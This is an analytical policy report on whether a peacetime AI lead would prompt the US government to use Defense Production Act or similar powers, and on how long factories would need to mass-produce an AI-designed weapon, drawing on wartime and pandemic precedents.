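| Period | Defense-order cases sent to court |
| --- | --- |
| Each of the last three prewar years | At most 23 |
| 2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 34 |
| January to August 2025 | 43 |

Nasibulin found in 2025 that the crimes parliament created in September 2022 had produced no convictions. The basic offenses apply only to a manager who has recently received an administrative penalty for a similar violation, and investigators must consult several regulations to determine what counts as a defense contract. Prosecutors mostly use a 2017 law on abusing one's position in carrying out a defense order. Reuters found that at least 34 people, including 11 company heads, had been charged in Moscow courts since the invasion with disrupting defense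 orders. The new crimes may still have frightened managers, who could not be sure that prosecutors would find them too difficult to use.

The arrests have continued in 2026. In February the owners and managers of a bearing factory in the Rostov region went on trial, accused of embezzling more than 2.2 billion rubles from defense contracts, according to Caucasian Knot's *Cases of billion-dollar embezzlement in defense procurement have reached the court* (2026). In May police arrested a deputy head of the tank maker Uralvagonzavod over a contract from 2016, when he worked elsewhere in the industry. He denied the charges. Uralvagonzavod wrote in a character reference that he had managed its conversion to war work and that its military contracts would suffer without him, according to Meduza's *Executive at Russia's top tank maker accused of embezzling funds* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s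 War Economy Driving Corruption Arrests in Defense Sector* argues that investigators had probably known about such schemes for years, and that the timing of the arrests reflects changed wartime priorities.

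## Whether a peacetime AI lead would trigger these powers

Russia's government adopted its new powers after it had started a war and needed more weapons. An *AI capability lead*, meaning the advantage of a country or its companies over rivals in the strongest AI systems, would be a very different reason to act. Suppose the United States is at peace, and AI systems in an American laboratory design an interceptor that costs a tenth as much as the current one. No rival has anything like it. Would the president order forges and chemical plants to put other work aside and make it?

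Three things could stop a government from using these powers in response to a peacetime AI lead. The law might not allow it, though that is the smallest obstacle. The government might not want to do it. Congress, the courts and companies might not let it continue long enough to matter.

### The law does not require a war

The DPA's definition of national defense, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in full, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction," aid to foreign militaries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity." It also includes disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. None of these requires fighting or a declared emergency.

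The new interceptor is plainly military production, and so are the motors and castings that go into it. A transformer for the laboratory's power supply could qualify as energy production. The laboratory's data center is harder to classify. The government could call it critical infrastructure, or an activity directly related to a weapons program, but that argument gets weaker as more of the computing goes to ordinary customers.

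The law professor Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the DPA still seems to allow fairly heavy-handed economic control. He suggests that a truly socialist president would benefit from reading it carefully.

Some of the larger powers do need something more.

| Power | What the president needs first |
| --- | --- |
| Priority ratings for weapons | A judgment that the order serves the national defense |
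| Rationing a material in the civilian market | Findings that it is scarce and that defense needs would otherwise cause hardship |
| Title III grants and purchases | A presidential determination, notice to Congress and money |
| Skipping most of those Title III steps | A declared emergency, or a finding that a shortfall would severely impair defense |
| Occupying land for a munitions plant on the day of filing | War, or the imminent threat of it |
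| Requisitioning property, capping prices and wages, settling strikes, controlling credit | A new act, because Congress let these DPA powers lapse in 1953 |
| Conscripting factory workers | A new act |
| Waiving environmental laws wholesale for weapons plants | A new act |

A president can easily declare a national emergency, and under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress can end one only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency over rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, so that he could restrict American investment in Chinese companies. A president who wanted to use emergency powers to protect an AI lead could use much the same wording.

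### What has prompted governments to act

The table compares several American cases, but the intervals it lists end at different legal steps. Only the pandemic interval ends with a contract for a particular company.

| Starting event | Legal step | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German attack in the west, May 10, 1940 | Law giving military contracts priority, June 28 | 49 days |
| The same attack | Law allowing plant seizures, September 16 | 129 days |
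| Invasion of South Korea, June 25, 1950 | Defense Production Act, September 8 | 75 days |
| COVID-19 emergency, March 13, 2020 | Ventilator contract with General Motors, April 8 | 26 days |
| National energy emergency, January 20, 2025 | Energy determinations, April 2026 | About 15 months |
| Pentagon starts work on a munitions agreement, September 2025 | Trump's munitions finding, June 11, 2026 | 9 months |

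The government moved fastest when the danger was sudden and visible to everyone. In 1940 and 1950 Congress had to write new laws and still finished the first of them within eleven weeks. In 2026 the law already existed, but the administration took much longer. Part of the delay on energy came from waiting for money, which Congress provided in July 2025. Roll Call reports that Trump then signed an executive order in March 2026 authorizing the Energy Secretary to offer incentives on a fast track, and the determinations followed.

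The munitions finding came from a shortage. According to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026), the war with Iran had strained American reserves, including critical interceptor missiles. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) described growing concern in Washington that manufacturers could not meet demand. Yet the finding only allowed voluntary agreements among companies. If a war that used up interceptors led to nothing more forceful than voluntary agreements, an AI lead alone seems unlikely to lead the government to compel companies.

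The October 2026 petroleum memorandum also followed a visible problem. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) notes that fuel prices were rising and supplies were disrupted when the memorandum authorized purchases and financial help, without naming any projects.

### Has an opportunity ever been enough?

The United States seems never to have compelled industry on a large scale solely to pursue an opportunity. Presidents have used the DPA to support things they simply favored, such as heat pumps and coal plants, but mostly by offering companies money, which rarely requires compulsion.

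The Apollo program is a closer precedent. President Kennedy gave it the top DX rating in April 1962, so its suppliers had to fill its orders before those of other customers, even in peacetime. But Kennedy had chosen the goal of a moon landing because the Soviet Union was ahead in space, having put the first person in orbit in April 1961.

The best historical comparison is probably the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The United States had a decisive weapon that no rival could make, and its leaders expected the monopoly to end, yet they did not rush to build as many bombs as possible. The stockpile held nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. Scarce uranium and the departure of wartime staff were partly responsible, but so were tight military budgets.

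The big expansion came only after the Soviet Union ended the American lead by testing its own bomb in August 1949 and North Korea invaded the South the next year. In November 1950 the government announced a huge new plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina. It took more than 200,000 acres for the plant and displaced about 6,000 people.

Congress responded to the American nuclear monopoly with one drastic peacetime law, which aimed to keep control of the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material and of most of the plants that produced it, and restricted information about nuclear weapons regardless of who had discovered it. An AI lead could easily prompt a similar law, with the government taking control of the strongest models and their secrets long before it ordered any factory to change its production schedule.

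The comparison with 1946 has limits. The United States was then exhausted by war, and many officials thought a Soviet bomb was years away. Today the leading AI countries are watching each other closely, and a lead might last only months.

### The case that a lead would trigger the powers

The best reason to think a government would act is that the lead would be short-lived. Suppose the laboratory is a year ahead, and a rival that catches up could copy the interceptor or design a way around it. If the forge needs eight months to finish its existing orders, two thirds of the lead is gone before it starts the new work. A priority rating could recover some of those months, and the president would have no better use for the lead later. Officials who expect to lose an advantage may therefore respond much as they would to a threat.

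Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to automate AI research and soon become *superintelligent*, meaning far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. They would then do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological advantage of perhaps 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army with few losses. He argues that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could therefore be decisive.

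Aschenbrenner predicts that the U.S. government will have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence." He expects officials to react suddenly, as they did in early 2020, when the country went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks. But he doubts that the government would literally nationalize AI companies. He thinks it might work with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with large contracts and considerable pressure.

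In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, the president uses the DPA directly. In one of its two endings, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer while a Chinese rival is close behind. To protect the lead, the president effectively shuts down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to the leader, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. The scenario also includes special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual permits.

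Reserving computing time for one company would at least resemble an allocation under Title I of the DPA. Forcing the other companies to sell their computers looks more like requisition, a power the DPA no longer includes. A president might try it anyway and count on the companies to settle.

In both works, the government acts because it fears China. Both are good arguments that a threatened lead would bring extraordinary measures, but they are less informative about a comfortable one. They are also predictions, so they can't show how real officials would behave.

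Trump's repeated use of the DPA gives some support to the view that presidents would invoke it early, without waiting for a crisis. Since March 2025 he has invoked it for minerals, several kinds of energy, munitions and petroleum. In September 2026 he gave the Interior Secretary powers like those the Energy Secretary already had, according to Roll Call, so more departments now have some experience of using it. Hegseth also threatened to use it against Anthropic in February.

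### Why a government might hold back

The fall of France was front-page news, whereas a lead in AI shows up in test scores that few voters follow or in weapon designs that the government keeps secret. Officials who wanted emergency money would have to either describe the designs, which would warn rivals, or ask Congress to trust them. It would also be hard to declare an emergency because a lead looks like good news, and even people inside the government would disagree about how large it was and whether it would produce better weapons.

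Civilian buyers would resist too. If the Pentagon put its plants first in line for transformers and electricians, some of the delayed customers would be the AI companies that had created the lead. These companies are rich, with good lawyers and easy access to the White House, and they could plausibly argue that delaying their data centers would help the rival catch up. The government would have to decide whether to use its lead to build weapons now or protect it for later, and the DPA contains no guidance on that choice.

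The third obstacle is the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* attributes low munitions stocks partly to years of inadequate budget requests. It argues that progress requires steady annual increases and cannot be achieved "by one-time infusions of cash alone." It also notes that fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military operated under stopgap funding.

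The bill shows that Congress prefers to expand production through multiyear contracts. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, it would provide $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts to buy nine kinds of missiles and rockets, including Patriot and THAAD interceptors. That is about three times what Congress has provided for all DPA activities since fiscal 2020. A multiyear contract gives a company a reason to expand without being ordered to.

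Even this large sum would go mostly to existing weapons. The bill includes $1.9 billion for newer munitions such as low-cost cruise missiles. A design that an AI system finished in January would have missed that year's budget, and the ban on new production under stopgap funding could delay it further.

The Hudson Institute describes the DPA's long-term record as mixed, which is a further reason for caution because a government exploiting an AI lead would want to keep making new designs for years.

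A lead alone would probably trigger the milder powers. Priority ratings for a promising new weapon would be almost automatic, because the Pentagon already rates much of what it buys. Title III grants for the weapon's scarcest components would be likely if money were available. Stopping civilian production, seizing plants or taking land quickly would probably have to wait for a scare, such as evidence that a rival had stolen the models or was about to overtake them. The scare could be unfounded. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead.

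### Biden's AI reporting order

The government has already used the DPA once because of what AI might become able to do. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the act to demand information from AI developers.

The order applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any model was publicly known to have used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company planning to train such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about:

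- its training plans and how it protected them from theft
- who owned the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, and how the owner guarded them
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon

Companies that owned very large computing clusters also had to report them. By the end of January 2024, about 90 days after the order, the White House said the department was using the DPA to compel reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

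This was mild compulsion, since companies had to disclose their work but were free to continue it. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to get goods made and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial technology in peacetime. His defenders could point to Title VII, which lets the president collect information about the industrial base. No court settled the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the quarterly rule became final.

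The order therefore lasted less than 15 months. It came from worry about dangerous capabilities, and nobody in the government used it to speed up production. The information would have been useful for that too, because a government can't act on a lead it doesn't know it has. Without mandatory reports, the government has to rely more on what companies tell it voluntarily or under contract.

### What Congress might change

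A president who used the DPA to exploit an AI lead would need Congress to keep renewing the act. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to contractors, reports that the 2025 lapse came during a debate over how broad the act should be. That debate has continued in H.R. 7688.

The Congressional Research Service reads the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) as confining the whole priorities power to emergencies and disasters. The restriction seems narrower than that, because the bill puts it in the subsection about controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market," next to the two findings that the law already requires. If courts apply the restriction only to that subsection, the Army could keep giving its interceptor orders priority ratings without any emergency.

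The bill would matter more if the president tried to ration transformers or stop a type of civilian production. He would first have to declare an emergency. The control would then expire after one year unless he personally reported to Congress that national defense required more time, in which case he could extend it for up to 180 days. Even with the extension, a factory that takes two years to build could lose its protected supply of equipment before it opened.

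The bill would also cut "or appropriate" from the requirement that a rated order be "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. Judges usually defer to the president on such questions, so the cut might have little effect. Still, if the country were already ahead in AI, the government would find it easier to show that faster production is appropriate than that it is necessary.

Other parts of the bill would make the DPA stronger. It would raise the maximum fine for defying an order from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also let the president waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies and, under Title III, permits for the infrastructure needed to produce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant." The waiver would apply to regulations, so it probably would not remove requirements written into environmental laws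 themselves. A new subcommittee would study how AI and other emerging technologies affect defense production.

Representative Warren Davidson, the bill's sponsor, also proposed adding its Title I limits to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

Some members of Congress want to use federal power to restrain AI development rather than speed it up. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how quickly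 capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by early December.

These bills would not stop the Pentagon from mass-producing a weapon that an AI system had already designed. They could reduce the number of such designs by slowing AI development, or by shortening the lead if rivals did not slow down too. They might also help the government understand much better what its companies could do. By passing one, Congress would be treating powerful AI chiefly as a danger, as it treated atomic energy in 1946. A buildout would still be possible, since the government could restrict the models while rushing the weapons into production.

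Courts would probably uphold an ordinary order for interceptors but more closely scrutinize an attempt to move computers from one AI company to another. Companies can also resist without going to court, by promising delivery dates they don't expect to meet or assigning their best people to other work. Public anger makes this risky during a war, but a company that delays work on a secret weapon in peacetime, when nobody can see an emergency, may face no consequences.

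### China's mobilization law

China's law grants much broader powers, but they also depend on a threat. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order full or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is in danger. If the danger is immediate, the government and the military leadership can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Officials can then requisition civilian property, with compensation, and call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for support work. The law also has the government choose companies in peacetime to prepare to switch to military production, which could save a good deal of time.

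In 2020 China revised a separate law on national defense, adding threats to its "development interests" as grounds for mobilization. That phrase is vague enough to cover foreign limits on China's access to advanced chips, though it would fit better if China were falling behind in AI than if it were ahead. But the Communist Party appoints the heads of the largest state-owned arms makers, so it could tell them to build an AI-designed weapon without invoking either law.

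## Estimating the delay from an AI design to mass production

Suppose the president does order production of an AI-designed weapon. If the country's lead in AI lasts a year, factories have about that long to deliver the weapon before rivals catch up. A rough estimate of the delay has three parts:

*Total delay = time to trigger and issue orders + longest track + climb to full output*

A *track* is a set of jobs that builders must finish before the first product comes off the line. Preparing the site and building is one track, getting machines and materials is another, and hiring and training the first workers is a third. All three can run at the same time, so only the longest adds to the total delay.

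Suppose the building will take 18 months, the machines 10 and the workers 6. Getting the machines in 5 months saves no time, because they can't be installed until the building is ready. Finishing the building in 12 months saves 6 months. Finishing it in 6 months saves only 8, because the machines still take 10.

The formula underestimates the delay when one track has to wait for another, since workers can't train on machines that haven't arrived. It overestimates the delay when a company starts work before it receives an order.

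### Willow Run

Willow Run was a plant near Detroit where Ford built B-24 bombers using methods from the car industry. The Army sent Ford letters of intent in February 1941, and construction began on April 18, according to *Chronology*, a published timeline of the plant and its housing. The first bomber came off the line on September 10, 1942, almost 17 months after construction began. Output peaked 18 months later, in March 1944. In April 1944 the plant made 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour, according to The Henry Ford's museum history, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

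The B-24 was an existing design, but Ford needed new tools to make it in quantity. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night designing tooling, and the tooling included more than 30,000 dies for stamping parts. The government kept changing the bomber, and each change required expensive updates to the assembly line. Most of the earliest aircraft went to training units because they were already out of date.

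The plant also had trouble housing and keeping workers. It had 22,435 workers by June 1942, but they had few places to live. Two weeks before the first bomber was finished, state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first temporary family apartments that August. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. It agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to other manufacturers, and by June 1944 it had a third fewer workers than a year earlier.

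Government orders and money mattered far more to Willow Run than compulsion did. Henry Ford already owned much of the land, and construction started nine months before the War Production Board existed. The board later made the housing shortage worse by cutting a planned town of 6,000 homes to 2,500. That may still have been the right decision, because it freed lumber and pipe for other war projects.

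### Synthetic rubber

Many people had foreseen the loss of natural rubber to Japan, but the United States had done very little about it before Pearl Harbor (Field 2025, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*).

The government's synthetic rubber plants went up quickly. In August 1942, builders at Institute, West Virginia, started the three units that made the rubber itself, and they had them running seven months later, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Units for styrene, one of the ingredients, took nine months. At the peak, nearly 7,000 people worked 12-hour days, seven days a week. Engineers reused the plant's blueprints for two other plants.

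PSLC, an educational website about polymers, gives national output of the main type of synthetic rubber.

| Year | Output, tons |
| --- | --- |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Government power helped the synthetic rubber program more than it helped Willow Run. Rubber companies shared patents to run the government's plants, as ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes. German companies had also already shown that this kind of rubber worked, which helped the program.

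Officials used other powers to conserve rubber until the new plants could produce it. The Rubber Survey Committee, which Bernard Baruch led in 1942, worried that the plants might be late in 1943. It recommended nationwide gasoline rationing, a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. These measures could save tires immediately.

### Ventilators

The ventilator program of 2020 had by far the shortest physical lag of these cases. General Motors (2020) gives the main dates in its announcement of the first deliveries.

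| Date in 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 17 | GM and Ventec hold their first call |
| March 20 | GM contacts its suppliers, and within 72 hours has a plan for every part |
| March 25 | Crews start preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana |
| March 27 | Trump orders the health department to use Title I on GM |
| April 8 | GM receives the DPA contract |
| April 14 | Mass production starts |
| August 31 | GM delivers the 30,000th ventilator |

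(The March 27 entry comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*.)

GM began production four weeks after the first call and filled the order four and a half months later. It averaged about 1,500 ventilators a week, while most ventilator plants made only tens, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. Respiratory Therapy (2020) reports one ventilator about every seven minutes, which is roughly the average over the whole contract, so the peak rate was presumably higher.

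Trump said GM was moving too slowly, but one manufacturing expert told Medical Xpress (2020) that "you can't get much faster than that." *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (Domonoske, 2020) reports that GM had also indicated it would make ventilators with or without a government order. The DPA could still help by requiring suppliers to sell parts to GM, and the contract guaranteed a buyer. Supply Chain Dive found it unclear how much the order helped, which seems fair.

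Besides Ventec's finished design, GM had other advantages that a weapons program might lack. The pandemic had shut its normal production lines, so it had managers, suppliers and factory workers available. Even so, most of the ventilators arrived after the pandemic's projected peak.

### Anduril's factory in Ohio

Anduril, an American defense technology company, announced Arsenal-1, a large weapons factory near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2025. Its first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* reports that production began in March 2026, ahead of a July target, and that the factory finished its first aircraft on July 27, which was 557 days after the announcement.

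Anduril saved time by starting in an existing building, which its strategy chief gave as the reason it could start production by July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory*. Pickaway County had also spent about 20 years preparing sites for manufacturers, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). About 30 workers had trained at the company's plants in California, and Anduril had already built prototypes.

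Emergency powers seem to have played little part. Anduril planned to invest about $1 billion of its own money, and Ohio's private development corporation provided a $310 million grant. The Ohio Governor's Office said in *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal”* that construction would begin after ordinary state and local approvals. Some of the orders may carry priority ratings.

In October 2026 the factory had more than 300 employees, up from 133 in late July, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). That was already more than the 250 expected by the end of the year. The goal is 4,000 employees by 2035.

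Full output is much less certain. Anduril first aimed to build about 50 aircraft a year and could build 150 with three shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Neither the goal nor the capacity measures actual deliveries. In June the Air Force chose the Fury for production, which should at least give the line steadier orders.

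### A drone at 10,000 a month

Suppose an AI system designs a small propeller-driven attack drone with a composite body, a piston engine and an explosive warhead, and the government wants 10,000 a month. This estimate counts the delay from when a prototype has passed its flight tests. Counting from the design would make it longer. Anduril says it took the Fury from a blank page to a built aircraft in 365 days, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*.

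The government has three options:

- It pays several existing factories to convert, and uses Title I to put their orders for parts and machines first. The companies agree, because Title I does not clearly let the president force them to make a new product.
- It builds a new plant on federal land, and Congress passes a law waiving most environmental review.
- It buys from a new plant on private land, with ordinary permits and no special priority for machinery.

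The table gives a low, middle and high estimate, in months, for each part of the delay. Estimates marked "Judgment" are not based on a close historical case.

| Part of the delay | Low | Middle | High | Basis, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders: converted plants | 1 | 3 | 9 | GM's contract in 2020; a rated order moving slowly through three suppliers; the Pentagon's munitions agreement |
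| Orders: federal land | 2 | 6 | 15 | Congress in 1940 and 1950; judgment; the energy determinations of 2026 |
| Orders: ordinary law | 3 | 6 | 12 | Judgment; an average stopgap plus two months of negotiation; a lost budget year |
| Building: converted plants | 1 | 4 | 8 | The Kokomo plant; judgment; judgment |
| Building: federal land | 9 | 18 | 31 | Institute (8), Willow Run (17) and judgment (30), each plus 1 for a short review |
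| Building: ordinary law | 11 | 29 | 54 | The same construction times, plus 3 for local permits (judgment), 12 for an assessment or 24 for an impact statement |
| Machines and materials: both options with emergency powers | 3 | 10 | 20 | Judgment; judgment; the explosives expansion at Biysk in Russia |
| Machines and materials: ordinary law | 6 | 14 | 24 | Judgment: three or four more months behind other customers |
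| First workers: converted plants | 1 | 2 | 4 | GM's hiring in Kokomo; judgment; judgment |
| First workers: new plants | 3 | 6 | 12 | Judgment, with the high value for a place short of housing |
| Climb to full output: all options | 5 | 12 | 18 | Ventilators; Russian shells and drones; Willow Run |

Some of these values are rough even where a real case supports them. Willow Run's 17 months included installing tools and assembling a bomber, so that figure probably overstates the time for construction alone. The Biysk plant was still unfinished after 20 months, so the high value for machines and materials could be too low.

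In the middle case for converted plants, the orders take 3 months, the machines and materials 10, and the climb 12, for a total of 25 months. The results for all three options, in months, are:

| Option | First drones: low / middle / high | 10,000 a month: low / middle / high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converted plants, Title I | 4 / 13 / 29 | 9 / 25 / 47 |
| Federal land, waivers | 11 / 24 / 46 | 16 / 36 / 64 |
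| New plant, ordinary law | 14 / 35 / 66 | 19 / 47 / 84 |

The low and high totals assume that everything goes well or badly at once, so most projects would fall well inside them.

With a one-year lead, no drones arrive in time in any of the middle cases. The converted plants come close, and their output becomes useful well before it reaches the full rate. If production rises steadily from zero to 10,000 a month over a year, they will make about 60,000 drones during that year.

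In the middle case, waivers and federal land save 11 months compared with an ordinary plant, all from a shorter review. Converting existing plants saves 22 months. A government short of time should therefore look for usable factories before waiving laws, although a converted factory has to stop making its previous products.

### Which part matters most

The next table shows how many months the total delay changes when one part goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

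| Part of the delay | Converted plants | Federal land | Ordinary law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger and orders | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Site and building | 0 | 21 | 40 |
| Machines and materials | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| First workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb to full output | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The delay depends most on the supply of machines and materials for converted plants, and on the site and building for new ones. Under ordinary law, the review and the construction contribute about equally to that 40-month range.

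The zeros for workers are misleading, because hiring also limits how fast production can rise. If each drone takes 60 hours of labor and each employee works 150 hours a month, the plants need 4,000 people. Anduril added about 60 a month between July and October 2026. At that pace, hiring 4,000 would take more than five years, though the company was not trying to hire that many people quickly. Willow Run added a net of about 1,700 workers a month in the year to June 1943, but this led to crowded housing and high turnover.

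Issuing priority ratings is a small part of the delay. GAO found that federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million of them from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or roughly a thousand a day. The wide range for triggers and orders comes mostly from how long officials take to decide and how long Congress takes to provide money or pass new laws.

### What AI could shorten

AI could probably help a great deal with tooling, since much of the tool design at Willow Run was drawings and calculations, but somebody still has to cut the steel dies. If tool design accounts for 3 of the 10 months for machines and materials, and AI cuts it to 1, the converted plants would start 2 months sooner. The plant on federal land would start no sooner, because its start date depends on when its building is finished.

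Scheduling is a more widely useful target because it affects the climb in all three options. If suppliers report honestly, software can easily do the component tracing that the War Production Board gave up on, and AI could suggest which jobs to move when a part is late. Cutting the climb from 12 months to 9 would save 3 months in each option.

AI can also draft permit applications and environmental studies. That could shorten the ordinary review by some months, but it cannot change a fixed comment period or make a county board meet sooner.

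The physical steps are harder to speed up. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, though they can often start using it sooner. A factory that orders a machine from a toolmaker with a full order book has to wait behind earlier customers, unless AI finds a way to make the part on equipment the factory already owns. A 500-hour engine durability test takes almost three weeks even if the engine runs continuously, and tests of how explosives age can take months. AI may help designs pass the first time, which would save a lot of time, but people will still want test results before they store thousands of warheads near a town.

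### Could robots and better design break the pattern?

Some people expect AI to make these historical cases poor guides. Willow Run needed so many workers and dies because of how people designed and built bombers in 1941. An AI system could design a weapon with far fewer parts, all from suppliers with spare capacity, and robots could assemble it without the need to recruit a huge workforce.

The evidence for better design is fairly strong. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes an airframe made of aluminum instead of titanium, with few castings or forgings. Anduril says 94 percent of the Fury's components are commercially available. In Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026), chief operating officer Matt Grimm said the company could cut a typical weapons program from 12 years to two or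 three. An Anduril executive told Janes that the company was making 15 times as many units in 2026 as in 2025, counting new products.

The same factory is evidence against relying on robots early. Anduril deliberately started with almost no automation. John Malone, who runs Fury production, worked at Tesla when it tried to automate the Model 3 line. He said the attempt "really threatened the ramp," and that Tesla ended up building cars in a tent. People can change how they do a job the same afternoon, while a specialized robot may need new tools and programming. More capable AI would reduce that difficulty, but the robots would first have to be mass-produced, and building and equipping a robot factory also takes time.

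The effect could still be large. Suppose better design cuts the wait for machines and materials from 10 months to 4, and robots cut the production ramp-up from 12 months to 4. The converted plants would then reach full output in 11 months instead of 25, which is within a one-year lead. The plant on federal land would still need 28 months, because its construction would take as long as before. Robots would break the pattern most clearly if flexible factories already existed when the design arrived.

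### Early signs of a late buildout

Officials can often see delays coming before a plant misses its first deadline. Useful warnings include:

- **The design keeps changing after the factory has ordered its tools.** This happened at Willow Run. A few changes are normal, but the factory should be able to say which version it will build first.
- **Nobody has ordered the slowest machines.** If the walls are going up and the presses or generators have no delivery dates, the building is probably no longer the longest track.
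- **Suppliers accept orders but offer later dates.** A two-month delay at one forge can affect several weapons programs.
- **Managers keep asking for higher ratings.** If many programs need a DX rating to get the same part, there is not enough of the part.
- **Unfinished products pile up.** Malone said the Fury line had room at first to set aside aircraft waiting for parts. If that space fills, production is running ahead of supply.
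- **People leave almost as fast as they arrive.** Hiring totals can hide this, so officials should ask how many trained workers are still there after three months.
- **Progress reports give money spent, floor space or capacity instead of deliveries.** GM's contract called for more than 6,000 ventilators by the end of May 2020, three months before the final deadline. An early quantity like that gives officials time to find another supplier or change the plan.
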